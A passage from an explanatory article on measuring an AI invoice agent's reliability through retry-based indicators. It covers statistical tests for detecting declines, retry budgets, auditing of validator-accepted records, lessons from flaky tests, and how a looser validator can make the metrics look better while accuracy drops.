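An operator can calculate four indicators from these records. The first column of figures is for the 1,000 invoices with a retry cap of three, and the second is for the same invoices with a cap of five. The third is for the consistent agent, which always fails on the same 400 invoices, with a cap of three.

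| Indicator | Invoice agent, cap of three | Invoice agent, cap of five | Consistent agent, cap of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-attempt success rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of successes that needed a retry | 35.9% (336 of 936) | 39.4% | 0% |
| Attempts per task | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.8 |
| Tasks that exhaust their attempts | 6.4% | 1.0% | 40% |

The first-attempt success rate measures the agent without retries, and it is the only one of the four measures that doesn't change with the cap. The share of successes that needed a retry shows how much of the dashboard's figure depends on retrying. Attempts per task is a guide to cost, and the share of exhausted tasks shows how much work is left for people.

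The combination also shows whether failures are due to chance or persistent. If many tasks run out of attempts but few successes needed a retry, as with the consistent agent, the firm should stop retrying the tasks that keep failing and find out what they have in common.

All four are more useful when the operator breaks them down by trigger and by tool. The breakdown by trigger separates network faults from the model's mistakes. For the breakdown by tool, the operator should divide each tool's failures by the number of calls to it. Suppose 200 of 2,000 supplier searches fail, along with 60 of 100 currency conversions. The supplier search causes more retries, but the currency tool is much less reliable, failing on 60% of calls compared with 10%.

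Operators can catch a bad update early by breaking down the first-attempt success rate by model version. Suppose a new version handles 200 of the 1,000 invoices and gets 48% right on the first attempt, while the old version gets 63% right on the other 800. The overall rate falls from 63% to 60%, which could easily be chance, but the 15-point difference between the versions almost certainly isn't. If a back-up model finishes a task, the failed attempts should count against the model that made them.

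### How many tasks it takes to notice a decline

Operators can set an alert that sends one message when the first-attempt success rate falls, though the firm needs enough invoices to tell a real fall from chance. An alert for every retry would send 560 messages for 1,000 invoices, and people would soon ignore them.

Suppose the rate falls from p₁ = 60% to p₂ = 55%. The standard approximation for the number of tasks needed in each period is:

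tasks per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so a comparison gives a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The comparison needs about 1,530 invoices from before the change and 1,530 from after it. A firm with 1,000 invoices a month would need over six weeks of data from each period. If years of data have already established the old rate, about 760 new invoices are enough.

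Larger falls show up much sooner. A drop to 50% takes about 385 tasks per period, while a drop to 58% takes about 9,500.

The next table gives the number of tasks for the same decline from 60% to 55%, depending on which figure the firm watches. The calculation treats the invoices as equally hard and the attempts as independent.

| Figure | Before | After | Tasks needed per period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
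| First-attempt success rate | 60% | 55% | 1,530 |
| Attempts per task, cap of three | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1,100 |
| Eventual success rate, cap of three | 93.6% | 90.9% | 1,520 |
| Eventual success rate, cap of five | 99.0% | 98.2% | 3,290 |

With a cap of three, the ordinary success rate reveals this decline about as quickly as the first-attempt rate. It becomes a poor way to detect the decline only when the cap is higher. The number of attempts per task works best because it also uses the later attempts, though it would lose some of that advantage if invoices varied in difficulty.

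Breaking the rate down by tool and model version can bring back the problem of too many alerts. If the firm checks 20 combinations every week at the 5% level, and the checks are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm each week. It could set alerts only on the overall rate and use the breakdowns to look for a cause. Or it could check each combination at a stricter 0.25% level, but then each would need about 2,900 tasks per period.

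### Retry budgets

A retry budget limits retries across the whole system as well as on each task. In the version Google described in its 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, each request gets at most three attempts, and a program stops retrying once retries make up 10% of its requests. The aim is to protect overloaded servers. If every request failed, three attempts at each would triple the traffic, but the 10% limit keeps the increase to about a tenth.

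Google's 10% limit would be far too strict for the invoice agent, because 36% of its attempts are retries on a normal day. It would allow 111 retries per 1,000 invoices and cut the eventual success rate from 93.6% to about 67%.

A retry budget somewhat above the normal level makes more sense. The agent usually makes 560 retries per 1,000 invoices, so the firm might allow 650. If the chance of success per attempt fell to 50%, the agent would need 750. The budget would block about 100 of these, and about 50 more invoices would end up with a person. That means more work for staff, but the decline now shows up as unfinished invoices as well as a larger bill.

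Network faults and rejected outputs should have separate retry limits. Otherwise an outage at the model provider could use up the retries the agent needs for its own mistakes.

### Auditing accepted records

The indicators depend on the validator's verdicts, so someone has to audit whether the accepted records are correct. Records accepted on later attempts usually have a higher error rate, so the audit should sample each attempt number separately.

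In the earlier example of easy and hard invoices, the validator accepted 600 records on the first attempt, 138 on the second and 76 on the third. A random sample of 100 would contain only about nine from the third attempt, too few to estimate their accuracy well. If the auditor instead checks 50 from each attempt, the expected shares correct are 83%, 52% and 38%, with standard errors of 5 to 7 percentage points.

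To get the overall figure, the firm must weight each result by the number of records it represents, which gives 74%. A plain average of the three would give the third attempt far too much weight and come out at 58%.

The auditor should compare each record with the original invoice without knowing which attempt produced it. A smaller sample of rejected records is also worth checking. If many of them are correct, the validator is causing unnecessary retries.

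### Test runs without retries

Production records can still miss retries in a layer that nobody thought to monitor. Regularly testing the agent with retries switched off avoids this. The firm could take 200 old invoices with known correct entries and run the agent on them in a copy of the accounts, with every loop limited to one attempt. It has to check the setting for each layer, since zero can mean no retries or unlimited retries.

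If the agent succeeds on 60% of first attempts in production but only 30% in the test, and the old invoices are no harder than the new ones, an inner loop is probably hiding failures. Switching the loops back on one at a time shows how many successes each adds. The firm may want to leave network retries on, since a brief fault at the provider would otherwise count as the agent's failure.

Running the same invoices before and after an update also lets operators use paired tests, which compare each task with itself and so remove much of the noise from differences in difficulty. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use two such tests on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, running each task three times in each setting.

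The first, McNemar's test, considers only whether the agent solved a task in every run. Let b be the number of tasks that it solves every time after the change but didn't before, and c the number that went the other way. The test statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that after an update, the invoice agent becomes reliable on 12 invoices and stops being reliable on 30. The statistic is 18² / 42, or 7.7, so the decline is probably real. If the agent became reliable on 82 invoices and stopped being reliable on 100, the net loss would still be 18, but the statistic would be only 1.8. With so many changes in both directions, a difference of 18 could easily be chance.

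The second, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, uses the number of successful runs per task, so it can detect an improvement from one success in three runs to two in three. It ranks the tasks by the size of the change and checks whether the gains outweigh the losses.

The two tests can give different results. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made the task instructions clearer, Kimi 2.5 succeeded in significantly more runs, but the number of tasks it solved every time rose by only nine, which wasn't significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 22 more tasks every time, a significant gain, but its successes per task didn't rise significantly. An operator who cares about both kinds of change should run both tests.

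After purely cosmetic changes to the desktop, Claude's average success rate fell only from 70.2% to 67.5%, but the number of tasks it completed on every attempt fell by 20. The decline was statistically significant in both tests.

The same experiments compared retries with a repair to the instructions. The table shows the average success rate per run. In the last two columns, a run includes up to five retries.

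| Model | Original instructions | Clearer instructions, no retries | Retries | Retries with specific feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 more than five retries did and helped Claude as much, but Kimi gained more from retrying. If one kind of task causes most of the retries, an operator should therefore check its instructions before raising the retry limit. A firm would probably see smaller gains, because the researchers used the benchmark's grading code to rewrite the instructions and its results to write the feedback.

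### The lesson of flaky tests

Programmers had a similar problem long before AI agents. A flaky test is an automatic check of a program that sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though the code hasn't changed. The fault may lie in the program, so rerunning the test until it passes can hide a real bug. If a bug makes a test fail half the time and the testing software reports a failure only after three failed runs in a row, it reports the bug in one of eight cases.

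In 2016, Google engineer John Micco reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at the company gave a flaky result and almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. When a passing test began to fail, a flaky test was involved 84% of the time, so developers had good reason to suspect that the failure didn't indicate a real bug.

Google let developers mark a test as flaky, after which it counted as failed only after three failures in a row. Micco conceded that this encouraged people to ignore the flakiness. Google also recorded how often each test's result changed. If a test became too unreliable, a tool filed a bug report and quarantined the test so that it no longer held up other work. Micco warned that even quarantining a test could hide a real fault in the program.

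Operators of agents can copy most of this. "Succeeded after a retry" should be a separate status from "succeeded" and "failed". If invoices from one supplier rarely succeed on the first attempt, the firm can send them to a clerk. It can also open a ticket for whoever maintains the agent, since rerouting the invoices doesn't fix the problem.

### Storage and privacy

At about one kilobyte each, the records of the 1,560 attempts at 1,000 invoices take up only 1.6 megabytes. The full text of an attempt with 20,000 tokens takes up roughly 80 kilobytes, which comes to 125 megabytes for all the attempts. The text may also include names and bank details.

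OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend that monitoring tools leave out prompts and outputs unless the user asks for them. For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive content, they suggest storing the text elsewhere, with its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the span. The firm could keep the small records for every attempt and the text only for a sample chosen for auditing. Wang advises deciding who may see the text, and how long to keep it, before turning recording on.

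Even the small records can leak information. A rejection message may quote an amount or a customer's name, so a fixed code such as "total doesn't match" is safer than the full message and easier to count. If the firm keeps only some of its traces to save money, it should calculate the four indicators before discarding the rest.

### Fewer retries from a looser validator

Once managers judge a team by its retries, the easiest way to improve the numbers is to make the validator less strict. The table shows how results for the same invoice agent, with a cap of three, change as the validator accepts more wrong records.

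| Wrong records accepted | Accepted on the first attempt | Successes that needed a retry | Attempts per task | Tasks that exhaust their attempts | Invoices entered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 60% | 35.9% | 1.56 | 6.4% | 93.6% |
| 20% | 68% | 29.7% | 1.42 | 3.3% | 85.3% |
| 50% | 80% | 19.4% | 1.24 | 0.8% | 74.4% |

All four indicators improve while the accounts get worse. A team could cause this without meaning to, for example by removing a check that seemed to reject too many records.

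Recording the validator's version with each attempt makes changes to the validator easy to spot. The firm can also keep a few hundred invoice records that it knows to be wrong and run them through the validator after every change. If the validator accepted 40 of 200 before the change and accepts 100 after it, the fall in retries isn't evidence that the agent improved. Running a second set of correct records can show whether the validator is so strict that it rejects good work. The people whose retry count is under review shouldn't maintain either set.
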